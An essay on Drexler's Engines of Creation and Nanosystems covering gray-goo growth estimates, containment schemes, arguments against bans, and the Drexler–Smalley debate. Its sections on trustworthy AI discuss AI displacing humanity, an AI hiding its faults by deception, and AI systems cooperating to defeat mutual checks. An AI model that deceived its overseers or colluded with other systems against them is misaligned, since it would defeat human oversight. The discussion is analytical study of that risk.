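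The estimate is weaker as a forecast than as arithmetic because it compares single parts, and a machine made of fast parts can still be slow if one essential process lags. In a brain running a million times faster, a synaptic process that takes a thousandth of a second would have to take a billionth. The mechanical relays in Drexler's notes switch in less than a billionth of a second, so a single relay could keep up, but a computer needs many switching steps to do anything useful. Drexler sensibly assigned the brain's fastest work to simpler switches and left only the slower changes to the mechanical computers, but the millionfold figure therefore depends on a division of labour that nobody had tested.

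The estimate also leaves out the quality of the thinking, and a poor engineer sped up a million times would still produce poor designs. Drexler needed either a program skilled at engineering or a copy of a brain that already had that skill, and in 1986 nobody knew how to make either. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler observed that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that early thinking about advanced AI had needed to extrapolate from human thought, and that people should now start from the AI systems they had built.

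Drexler recognised that the need for experiments would also limit how much faster machines could make engineering. If 1 percent of a project's time went to waiting for tests that nobody could hurry, even instant thought would make the project only 100 times faster. He answered that engineers run so many experiments because ordinary materials are hard to predict. Nobody can say in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, for example, because that depends on tiny cracks. Products built atom by atom would behave predictably, so designers could often calculate instead of testing. When they did need a test, assemblers could build the equipment in minutes, run a million experiments at once and move their tiny arms about a million times faster than a human arm.

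This is a good answer for molecular engineering after the first assembler, but it does not help anyone still trying to build one. *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier paper in Lenat's series on EURISKO, explains that a program might suggest promising experiments in molecular biology, but no machine at the time could carry them out and report the results. The fields best suited to automated discovery were mathematics, programming and games, which a computer could handle without touching the outside world. Drexler was extrapolating from EURISKO's victories in a game to chemistry, where progress depends on laboratories.

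Drexler expected progress to run in stages. Design programs would help people develop assemblers, assemblers would be used to build much faster AI, and that AI would quickly bring many technologies to the limits set by natural law. Progress in those fields would then stop at what he called a "lofty plateau". The steep rise resembles a singularity, but Drexler thought he could predict roughly where it would end because the laws of physics were already known.

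### Servants or successors

Most of the ideas in chapter 5 came from other people, whom Drexler usually named. Dennett contributed the idea of a mind that tests its actions on an internal model, Minsky the society of agents, Lenat a working program, and McCarthy the building full of minds. Drexler's main contribution was to connect these ideas with assemblers. He argued that molecular machines made copying a brain plausible, used the copied brain to estimate the speed of thought, and concluded from that speed that technology could change faster than governments were ready for. He cited Minsky to make thinking machines seem possible, and none of the danger in the chapter comes from the work he cited.

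Drexler quotes only one forecast by Minsky, and it is reassuring. In *U.S. News & World Report* in November 1981, Minsky said that the modestly intelligent machines of the near future promised only the comfort of "tireless, obedient, and inexpensive servants". Several pages before this quotation, Drexler writes that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence", or could help to build a better world. The statements are compatible because Minsky was talking about modest machines in the near future and Drexler about advanced ones later on. Drexler quotes Minsky to show that the decisive breakthroughs were still years away, and then insists that genuine AI will arrive.

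Drexler did not think anyone could prevent the development of AI. Japan had announced an $850 million programme in 1981, the US Department of Defense a $600 million one in 1983 and the Soviet Union a smaller one in 1984. If one country stopped, others would take the lead, and if visible research stopped everywhere, cheap computers would let it continue in secret. Only an immensely powerful world government could end it for good, and he considered that remedy terrifying. He wanted people to start building institutions to manage AI while it was still weak. He also suggested that AI systems might help people control AI.

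Forty years later, automated engineering has advanced furthest in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. These systems run on ordinary chips, and building them required neither an assembler nor a copied brain.

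## The book's warnings about replicators and AI, and its proposed safeguards

In chapter 5, Drexler presents fast thinking machines mainly as engineers. In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", he treats them as a danger alongside replicators and makes almost the same argument about both. He says evolution has restricted living things to a narrow range of materials and methods, such as building with protein and thinking with slow neurons. Engineers can use anything the laws of physics allow, so their machines could eventually beat organisms at survival and people at thinking.

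### Threats from machines and from states

A replicator could do great harm without being much better than a living thing. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants and cover the land with foliage that no animal can eat. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria, able to feed on almost anything, could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust in days. People who followed nanotechnology already called this the gray goo problem, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. Drexler explained the name as a reminder that machines able to destroy all life might still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass, since winning an evolutionary contest would not make them valuable.

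*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, traces worries about machines that multiply and displace life back to writers of the 1910s. It credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

Drexler's warning about AI takes up only a few short paragraphs. He argues that AI systems that cooperate as people do could out-think whole societies as well as individuals. Because knowledge and power can each bring the other, such systems might gather enough of both to displace humanity, "depending on their natures and their goals". He does not say which goals would be dangerous or how a machine might come to have them. The warning is still AI risk thinking in the full sense, because it treats the machines themselves as the threat. In response, he states only one aim at this point, which is to make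 thinking machines into law-abiding citizens.

Drexler gives several times as much space to governments. He warns that a state that developed assemblers first could copy existing weapons in better materials within days, then build new ones its engineers had designed in advance. AI systems able to build better AI systems would add an "explosion of capability" that would be hard to foresee. Nuclear bombs need rare isotopes and heavy equipment, whereas the right replicator could end life even if it were only a speck made of ordinary elements. Bombs are also useless for governing people day to day, but nanomachines could watch and drug them, and AI that understood speech could listen to everyone without the state having to employ half the population as listeners.

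Rulers have always depended on human labour, which Drexler thought gave them a reason to keep their subjects alive. With assemblers and intelligent robots, a state could discard anyone, in principle everyone, and still prosper. A democracy might release its citizens from work and taxes. But a state that existed to exploit people would no longer need them, and Drexler thought it more likely to kill them than enslave them.

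The threats from AI and from states call for different remedies. An AI that always obeys its owner will not act on its own, but it makes an oppressive owner stronger. Drexler therefore needed trustworthy machines and trustworthy institutions to direct them, and he spends most of chapters 11 and 12 looking for both.

### How fast replicators could spread

The speed at which gray goo would replicate comes from an example in chapter 4. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, and Drexler assumed that an assembler could place atoms at about that rate. He estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would need 1,000 seconds to copy itself, about as long as a bacterium takes.

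A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds makes 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion. Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. A replicator of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the population would reach a ton after 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

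As Drexler said, the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before that. Replicators can keep doubling only while food, energy and space last, and in 1986 he did not calculate how long that would be outside the bottle. Freitas did that calculation in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), which he wrote soon after the computer scientist Bill Joy renewed public alarm about gray goo. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the living world.

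Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator able to live on wild plants and animals would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one such machine and its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. He then looked for limits on that speed.

Distance protects people against a laboratory accident but not against a determined attacker. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only forty minutes if an attacker released them at a million sites. Scarce ingredients would limit replicators more. The molecular machines that engineers had designed by 2000 contained far more sulphur than living tissue does, and waiting for sulphur could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, unless someone found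 a design that needed less.

Heat was the most restrictive limit. Breaking and forming chemical bonds wastes energy, and Freitas took 100 million joules per kilogram of machinery as typical of foreseeable designs. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it all would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Over twenty months, that averages about 10¹⁶ watts, or 6 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet. It would warm the surface by about 4°C, which climate scientists would notice at once. Goo that completed its last doubling in twelve days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

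On these figures, Drexler's "matter of days" is far too short, but they assume that replicators waste a lot of energy. Freitas calculated that if a replicator wasted only a thousandth as much, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. He knew of no design that efficient, and he doubted that early ones would do much better than natural enzymes. Peter McCluskey's *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000) disputed the assumption that all the waste heat would hold back the spread.

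Freitas's "gray dust" case is less comforting than his average. The replicators float in the air, run on sunlight and build themselves from the carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen around them. They could block out the Sun in two days. Instruments of the time could detect a 1 percent dimming, but only three and a half hours would then remain before total darkness. Much better sensors might detect one hundred-millionth of the final amount of dust, which at the same growth rate would give about fourteen hours' warning. Freitas proposed a defence in which tiny robots, dropped in 88-kilogram loads over a million sites, would drag a fine net through the atmosphere. One sweep would take about a day, and the plan would require building and storing the robots beforehand.

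The paper started an argument on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to the subject, but objected that the defence was much more advanced than the attack. Freitas had imagined 10²¹ monitoring robots visiting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought gray goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone built such a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute whom Freitas had thanked for comments on the paper, agreed with Finney in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of the paper, answered under the same title (2000) that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots. Such sensors would help find goo that produces detectable heat, but they offer no way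 of stopping it once found, and gray dust would show up as dimming instead.

### The revision of 2004

Four years later Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Drexler (2004) explained the paper to newspaper readers in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He argued that machines that do not copy themselves can manufacture things with molecular precision more simply and efficiently, so nobody has a commercial reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would require. He now pictured a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a printer. Gray goo remained physically possible, but he called it an "obsolete distraction".

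The revision kept growth by doubling, as the word "exponential" in the title implies. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes a tabletop factory that could make its own duplicate in an hour. If every factory did this every hour, one would become about 17 million in a day. But the factories would stop unless people supplied them with prepared chemicals and power, so they could not spread through the wild on their own. The change therefore removes most of the danger of an accident, but it does little to reduce the danger from states, which could use the same factories to make weapons. Drexler agreed that the main risk lay in what people would choose to do.

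The lack of a commercial motive does not rule out malice. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology still considered gray goo possible, though unlikely. Freitas had also thought an accidental release very improbable, because building a machine able to eat all kinds of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort. He had devoted part of his paper to attackers who would make that effort.

Drexler said in 2004 that he would still have described the risks, but would have given this one a less catchy name. In 2006 he also blamed a misreading of *Engines of Creation* for the popular image of insect-like robots that inevitably run wild. He had some reason to, since the book says that sensible engineers would make replicators "useful but harmless". But it also makes replicators the normal means of production, and the vat that grows a rocket engine is full of their descendants, so readers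 could be alarmed by chapter 11 without misreading it.

### Containing the first assemblers

Drexler assumed that some organisation, probably controlled by one or more governments, would develop assemblers first. He called it the leading force and asked what it should do if well-meaning people could set its policy. Its main difficulty would be that dangerous replicators would become possible before defences against them, because those defences would have to be built with assemblers. Drexler therefore expected a period of danger and proposed several ways of getting through it.

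Engineers could begin by making their replicators harmless. They could give each machine a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also prevent it from evolving. A bacterium can survive many small changes to its genes, but most computer programs fail when altered at random. A replicator that follows a computer's instructions would fail in the same way, and it could use spare copies of those instructions to correct errors.

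Engineers can remove a replicator's ability to change and still have a useful tool, but they can't take the same precaution with AI, because an AI's usefulness comes from its ability to change. Drexler names EURISKO as an exception to the rule that altered programs fail, and he says elsewhere in the chapter that any real AI must form ideas, vary them, test them and discard the bad ones, or it would be "stupid, stubborn, or insane". He does not comment on this difference, which is where his parallel between the two threats is weakest.

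The leading force would meet ordinary needs by distributing *limited assemblers*, which make only the products their designers have programmed and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. People could have cheap houses, computers and medical devices without being able to make weapons, and they would have less reason to steal an unrestricted assembler or develop their own.

Scientists and engineers would need more freedom, so Drexler proposed the *sealed assembler laboratory*, a thumb-sized plastic object that plugs into a computer. Inside, millions of assemblers work in a space no wider than a human hair. Around this space, from the inside out, are sensors, a small explosive charge in a shell, and diamond under tension with more sensors. Any attempt to break in or out sets off the charge, which burns almost as hot as the surface of the Sun and destroys the contents. Users could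 build anything in the laboratory, including voracious replicators, but only information would come out. After a public safety review, limited assemblers would make the approved designs for general use.

Information is also the weak point of the sealed laboratories, because a person who perfects a dangerous replicator in one can keep the design until an unrestricted assembler is available. Drexler concedes something close to this in his notes, where he writes that people might use the laboratories to develop machines that can make assemblers but can themselves be built without them.

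Drexler wrote that the leading force could gain more time by hiding how it had built the first assemblers. It could destroy or lock away the designs for its early protein machines without slowing its own work, because those machines would soon be obsolete. He said all these measures would only delay others, who would eventually succeed. Stopping them would require universal policing on a totalitarian scale, which he considered about as dangerous as the replicators.

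### Redundancy and trustworthy AI

A lasting defence would need machines that almost never fail. Drexler argued that engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if they include enough spares. He gave the example of a bridge hanging from cables, each of which breaks at random about once a year and takes a crew a day to replace. The bridge needs five cables to stay up. If it has six, the operators clear the traffic when one breaks, and the bridge falls only if another snaps before the crew has finished.

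Six cables produce six breaks a year. After each one, five cables are left, each with a 1 in 365 chance of breaking that day, and one more break would destroy the bridge, so the chance of losing it is about 5 in 365. Six times 5/365 is 0.082 collapses a year, or one about every 12 years, compared with Drexler's figure of about ten. He wrote that the bridge should last more than ten million years with ten cables, and more than ten thousand times the age of the Earth with fifteen. According to a note in the web edition, a reader found a problem with the mathematics, but the lesson still holds. If crews can mend several cables at once, the ten-cable bridge should last about five billion years, so Drexler's figure is cautious.

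All of this assumes that the cables break independently. Suppose (the example is not Drexler's) that the bridge has fifteen cables and therefore fifteen breaks a year, and that one break in a hundred whips across the deck and cuts all the other cables. The bridge would then fall 0.15 times a year, or about once every seven years, which makes it less safe than a bridge with six cables and no shared weakness. Adding more cables would make it even less safe, because each one adds more breaks.

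Drexler knew that independence mattered, and wrote that engineers who want a dependable link between two islands should build two bridges of different designs and add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. He called using different designs "design diversity" and reported that researchers at UCLA had applied it to software. Several programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the computer ran them all and chose the answer by vote.

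Drexler concluded that AI could be made trustworthy in a similar way, "at least by human standards". An advanced AI would consist of many simple parts, some proposing ideas and others rejecting them, and the parts that reject actions on ethical grounds would serve as its conscience. Drexler again cited *The Society of Mind* for this picture of intelligence, so part of the book's case for trustworthy AI came from Minsky's theory. He also drew on William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who suggested modelling AI programs on the scientific community, with its proposers, supporters and critics. He added that machines that think a million times faster than people would have more time for second thoughts.

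Several AI systems could also check one another, as the branches of a government do under a constitution. Drexler added in a note that not every system would have to be trustworthy, as long as some were and could help people plan precautions against the rest. That requirement is much easier to meet, but people would still have to know which systems to trust.

The bridge comparison leaves out two difficulties. First, a crew can replace a broken cable because the break is visible, but an AI that deceives people conceals its fault. Drexler had warned in his notes to chapter 5 that a machine able to pass for human would be good at deception. Second, AI systems can cooperate, which is how he expected them to out-think whole societies. Systems that can cooperate against people may not remain independent checks on one another, especially if their makers built them in similar ways. More checkers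 would then give no more safety than extra cables that all share a weakness.

The *Agora* system, named after the Greek marketplace, avoids some of this. Drexler was developing the proposal with the computer scientist Mark Miller, and the two later wrote papers on markets in computing. In an Agora, many separate programs would sell one another services. One might suggest a change to a design, and another might charge for analysing it. Most would be simple and specialised. Good designs would emerge from these exchanges much as species emerge in nature, perhaps just as mindlessly. Because many people would write the programs and many machines would run them, no group could easily take over the whole system.

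An Agora automates engineering without a single mind that has its own plans, so it fits Drexler's preference for technical AI over social AI. It does less to prevent people from misusing it, because customers get the designs they pay for, and a government that wanted weapons could pay a great deal.

### Active shields

Drexler meant limited assemblers and sealed laboratories to allow time to develop what he called an *active shield*, an automated defence made of nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Unlike a fixed wall, which can be breached once and for all, the shield could respond to attacks. Developers would improve it by running both sides of an arms race in sealed laboratories, where engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would pit replicators against defences, much as EURISKO had pitted fleets against one another. They would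 then test the best shields in Earthlike surroundings in space.

Drexler also used the term "active shield" in a wider sense, for a system that protects without threatening anyone, and applied it to missile defence. A system of sensors and weapons in orbit could fire automatically, and only at a massive launch by either side, so no general could use it to attack.

Drexler takes some of his evidence that shields can work from nature and society. Cells resist viruses, immune systems resist bacteria, and police resist criminals. Defenders know the ground, can store supplies, and usually have allies nearby. Drexler admits that such defences often fail, but he does not explore what a failure would mean. When an animal's immune system fails, the animal dies but its species goes on, and immune systems improved through a very large number of such deaths. A shield against replicators that can consume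 all life must work every time, including the first.

He also admits that the attacker has the easier job, because a shield is much harder to design than the replicators it has to stop. He compares the difference to that between an immune system and a bacterium. He relies on AI to overcome this disadvantage. If the leading force has automated engineers that work a million times faster than people, it can give the shield a million years' worth of engineering in one year. He thinks this might be enough to prepare for every physically possible threat.

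The plan therefore depends on trustworthy AI arriving before anyone releases a replicator. Drexler's own forecast makes this difficult, because he expected engineers to use assemblers to build the fastest AI. The danger from replicators would begin with the first assembler, before the means of ending it existed. A fast but untrustworthy AI would be worse than none, since it would be designing a planet-wide network of machines with orders to destroy whatever they identified as a threat. On Drexler's reasoning, people would have to solve the problem of AI first, although he treats replicators and AI as parallel dangers.

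Drexler makes the shield's task easier by assuming that it will never face a rival power. The leading force would probably have an overwhelming military advantage for a time and would use it to stop opponents from catching up. After that, the shield would only have to handle what criminals or rebels could build in secret. But this would give one group more power than anyone has ever held, and the same chapter has just warned at length about states. Drexler proposes constraining the leading force with checks and balances, public scrutiny and the ordinary principles of liberal democracy, and he considers sloth a greater obstacle than wickedness.

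### The case against bans

Despite the plan's risks, Drexler rejects every kind of ban in chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival", extending his earlier argument about AI research to nanotechnology. A national ban could succeed only where citizens have the power to win it, so it would give the lead to a more repressive state. He considers a worldwide ban more promising but sees two obstacles.

One obstacle to a ban is that there is no natural place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, which separates them from other technology, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Each step brings medical, military or commercial benefits, so negotiators would have trouble agreeing where to stop. The other obstacle is that reactors are large enough to inspect, but replicators are microscopic and software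 is intangible. No inspector could be sure that a hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough. To enforce a ban by war, one country would have to conquer others armed with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever.

Freitas and Merkle reached a similar conclusion in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They expected that attempts to block research would fail, and that the first people held back would be responsible people working on defences.

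Drexler also opposed a secret all-out race, since the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. A balance of power would be no safer, because with fast replicators or advanced AI a one-day delay might be fatal. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead long enough to work carefully, and to reassure their opponents by being as open as they could. Inspectors might learn what a shield could not do without learning how to make one, just as someone can tell that a plastic box will not fly without knowing how to make the box. Activists could help by delaying particular dangers until defences were ready.

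His first objection is strongest against a ban on a whole field. Freitas later recommended something narrower, an immediate moratorium on artificial replicators that can forage for themselves. It would cover only non-biological hardware and allow computer simulations to continue. That limit is reasonably clear, and because Drexler himself held in 2004 that manufacturers had no need for such machines, a moratorium after that point would do industry little harm. AI has no equally distinct device to ban, because the same general abilities make a system useful and dangerous.

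The objection about inspection is now weaker for AI. Drexler imagined a hacker finishing the work at home, but developers now train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make the chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings. People who favour international limits argue that inspectors could count and monitor chips, as they do rare isotopes in nuclear arms control, without having to find the software. Governments could also cap the computation used in one training run, though any such cap would be arbitrary, if measurable.

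Critics of this argument reply that only the first developers to reach a given level of ability need large sites. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach that level, so a limit that covers the leading companies one year may miss much smaller groups a few years later. A finished model is also a file that its makers can publish or thieves can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Counting chips shows how much work a site can do, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn what the work is for. Drexler had already observed that inspection this close is nearly the same as cooperation. Governments that wanted to halt the largest training runs could probably do so for some years, which is more than Drexler thought possible but much less than a permanent ban. Such a delay would help his own strategy, provided that people used it to prepare.

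## Drexler's doctorate under Minsky and the dispute over molecular machines

Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* for general readers, so it contained few calculations that a skeptical chemist could check. He supplied more in his 487-page doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he wrote with Minsky as his advisor.

### How Drexler got the degree

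According to McCray, MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve Drexler's plan of study. Drexler instead took his doctorate, the first in molecular nanotechnology, at the Media Lab, where Minsky was a founding member. The lab's graduate programme, Media Arts and Sciences, belonged to the School of Architecture and Planning, so MIT's library files the thesis under architecture.

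The refusal is weak evidence against Drexler's science, because a department considers a plan of study before there is a thesis to judge. But it left him needing a sponsor. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that nobody except Minsky was daring enough to supervise a project that crossed so many disciplines. Kurzweil calls Minsky his mentor and admires Drexler's work, so he may exaggerate, but the refusal fits his account.

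Minsky played down his part, joking in his talk to the Foresight Institute that he had signed Drexler's thesis, but that Drexler "would not have signed mine" if he had tried to write one. Drexler had begun the work as notes for a course he taught at Stanford in 1988, and he was still a visiting scholar there when Garfinkel (1990) published a critique of nanotechnology in *Whole Earth Review*. He therefore probably did much of the work far from Minsky, on physics and chemistry that were not Minsky's subjects. Minsky seems to have helped mainly through his willingness to supervise the thesis and his reputation.

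Minsky also defended molecular machines to sceptics. He said that many "otherwise excellent colleagues" objected that quantum mechanics makes the position of an atom uncertain, so nobody could build reliable machines from atoms. Minsky replied that quantum mechanics is what makes molecules stable. If atoms obeyed Newton's physics, they would resemble tiny solar systems, and two that came close would disturb each other's electrons and soon break up. Quantum mechanics allows electrons only certain energy levels, so a molecule can stay unchanged for billions of years. Minsky called this "quantum certainty". But a machine's moving parts must also be in the right place at the right time, and Drexler had to show by calculation that they would be.

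The critics disagreed about what "nanotechnology" meant. In Garfinkel's article, Rick Danheiser, a chemistry professor at MIT, took it to mean synthetic organic chemistry, and Howard Craighead of Cornell took it to mean very fine chip-making. Drexler replied in *Under Special Conditions, Chemistry Can Build Stable Nanostructures* that both fields already had names and that his own proposal had no other name. By Danheiser's definition, chemists were already practising nanotechnology and did not need assemblers to do it.

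### Calculating what physics allows

Drexler published the thesis with minor changes as *Nanosystems* (1992). The Association of American Publishers named it the best computer science book of the year, although MIT's computer scientists had turned down his plan of study.

Drexler called his method "theoretical applied science". It resembles design-ahead, his earlier idea of designing devices before the tools to build them exist. He chose designs simple enough to analyse, left wide margins for error, and calculated their minimum performance, which a better design might exceed. The method can show that a machine would work if built, but not that anyone can build it.

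The first difficulty is heat, which keeps every small part vibrating. If a spring-like support holds a part in place, the typical distance σ by which it strays is given by

σ² = *k*T / *s*

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *s* is the stiffness of the support. To take an example that is not Drexler's, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a seventh of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Suppose an operation fails if the part is more than 0.1 nanometres too far to one side. That will happen about once in two million tries. With twice the stiffness, it will happen about once in 500 billion. Small gains in stiffness therefore cut errors enormously, which is one reason Drexler preferred diamond-like materials to protein.

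Quantum mechanics usually adds little to this spread. For a part that vibrates a trillion times a second at room temperature, it increases σ² by only about 0.2 percent. This is why Minsky could tell his colleagues that heat mattered more than quantum uncertainty. He said the most serious problem for Drexler's mechanical computers was damage from cosmic rays, which would happen under Newton's physics too.

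Drexler then combined the parts into a design for a factory. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory takes in small organic molecules in solution, sorts them and passes them through ten stages, in which progressively larger machines join progressively larger pieces. It could make an object of about one kilogram in about an hour. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each device at the smallest scale placed a million atoms a second, one at a time, the factory would need about 14 million billion of these devices. Nobody could assemble that many by hand, so Drexler's plan depends on factories making parts for other factories.

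Drexler left the route to the first factory until the last chapters, where he worked backwards from the finished system to simpler ones, then to machines that work in liquid, and finally to blocks that assemble themselves as molecules drift together. Engineers usually work in the opposite order, and his approach left the hardest practical question to the people who would take the first steps. One critic complained that "assembler" was only a name for something nobody knew how to do, like a plan for making cars in a world without lathes or welding. Supporters replied with an example from the history of computing. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* pointed out that people understood the electrical relay in the 1820s and the idea of a programmable mechanical computer soon afterwards. But engineers did not build computers from relays until about a century later,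 so the comparison also suggests that a sound idea can take a long time to put into practice.

### Rod logic

Drexler's most detailed design was for a computer with no electronics. It used *rod logic*, in which a rod slides between two positions that stand for 0 and 1. Each rod has knobs along it, and other rods cross it at right angles. When a rod is in one position, its knob blocks a knob on the crossing rod, and when it is in the other, the crossing rod is free to move. The machine pulls gently on the crossing rod, and whether that rod moves gives the answer.

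If several input rods cross one output rod, the output can move only when none of them blocks it. Suppose that each input blocks the way when it stands at 0. The output then moves only if every input is at 1, which is the logical operation AND. If the inputs block at 1 instead, the output moves only if all of them are at 0, which is NOR. Combinations of such gates can carry out any calculation that an electronic processor can. A reviewer on Slashdot, who admitted to drooling over them, copied out Drexler's main estimates for these computers:

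| Quantity | Estimate in *Nanosystems* |
|---|---|
| Volume of a logic gate | about 10 cubic nanometres |
| Switching time | about 0.1 billionths of a second |
| Energy lost per switch | less than 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Instructions per second for each watt | 10¹⁶ |
| Instructions per second in a compact parallel machine | 10²¹ |

The last two figures imply a power of 100 kilowatts. Drexler thought a coolant could remove that much heat from one cubic centimetre. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas gave slightly larger sizes for Drexler's design, about 16 cubic nanometres for a gate and 40 for a register, which stores one piece of data.

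The energy figure is low because Drexler's design avoids most erasures. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must give off at least 0.7*kT* of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. After a calculation, Drexler's machine instead draws the rods back in reverse order, so the springs return most of the energy stored in them. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, this cuts the loss during the reversible part of the work to about 0.003*kT* per gate, less than 1/200 of the minimum for erasing a bit. The machine must still give off the full heat of erasure when it clears a register to make room for new data.

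Rod logic would have been fast for 1992, with a clock of about a billion cycles a second, but ordinary electronic processors reached that speed in 2000. Its remaining advantages would be small size and energy efficiency. The most efficient supercomputers of 2025 performed about 7 × 10¹⁰ calculations per joule, less than a hundred-thousandth of Drexler's figure, though his instructions and their calculations are not quite equivalent units. Minsky liked rods partly because atoms in strong bonds stay where they are, whereas electrons may tunnel out of very small circuits. He added that if a design had a fault, the builders could make it bigger. His former student Danny Hillis and others had already built a working computer out of Tinkertoy.

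These figures supported the argument in *Engines of Creation* that molecular machines could supply vast amounts of computing power. *Nanosystems* makes no argument about AI risk. Drexler discusses automated design as a way to manage large numbers of parts, and factories that make more factories as a question of productivity. So by signing the thesis, Minsky approved of Drexler's engineering a second time and again took no position on his warnings about machines that outgrow their makers.

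### Fingers, enzymes and water

The wider research community mostly ignored Drexler. MIT Technology Review described enthusiasts and mainstream researchers at a Foresight meeting as two cultures largely unaware of each other's ideas. In *Drexler*, a review of Ed Regis's popular book *Nano!*, the Oxford chemist Peter Atkins dismissed the "cavalier chemistry" of the whole vision and saw no reason to worry yet about gray goo.

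Richard Smalley of Rice University was a more formidable critic. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and he campaigned for government funding of nanoscale research. He had entered the field because of *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible. Drexler (2001) made the opposite case in the magazine that month, in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*. In December 2003 they answered each other directly in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

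Smalley pictured an assembler that moved single atoms with tiny fingers. To control a reaction, it would also have to hold the neighbouring atoms, each with a separate finger. But the fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit. This was his "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and could not be released.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Since 1981 he had written about positioning reactive molecules, whose own bonds hold their atoms together. He also had an answer to the stickiness problem. In one reaction he designed, a tool carries a small carbon fragment to a surface, which the fragment bonds to. The tool then twists a quarter turn to break one of its two bonds with the fragment, and pulls away to break the other. Smalley objected that a molecule has many atoms that could go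 astray, and that controlling them would take even more fingers. But Drexler had pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without any fingers, and Smalley accepted this. Drexler clearly won this part of the dispute.

The mention of enzymes gave Smalley a better argument. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and water-based chemistry cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that either the assembler was a kind of living thing, with all the limits of life, or Drexler had to explain an enzyme-like chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley overstated enzymes' dependence on water, since the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown that some work in organic solvents. Drexler did not rely on that in his second letter, and said instead that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in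 a vacuum, and accurate positioning would do much of an enzyme's work by repeatedly pressing the right parts of two molecules together while keeping everything else away.

Smalley thought pushing molecules together was not enough to control how they reacted. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by shoving them together. When two molecules react, all the atoms near the new bond shift at once, and the reaction can go wrong in many ways. An arm controls only a few of these movements. He agreed that the arm would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually not be the one its designer wanted.

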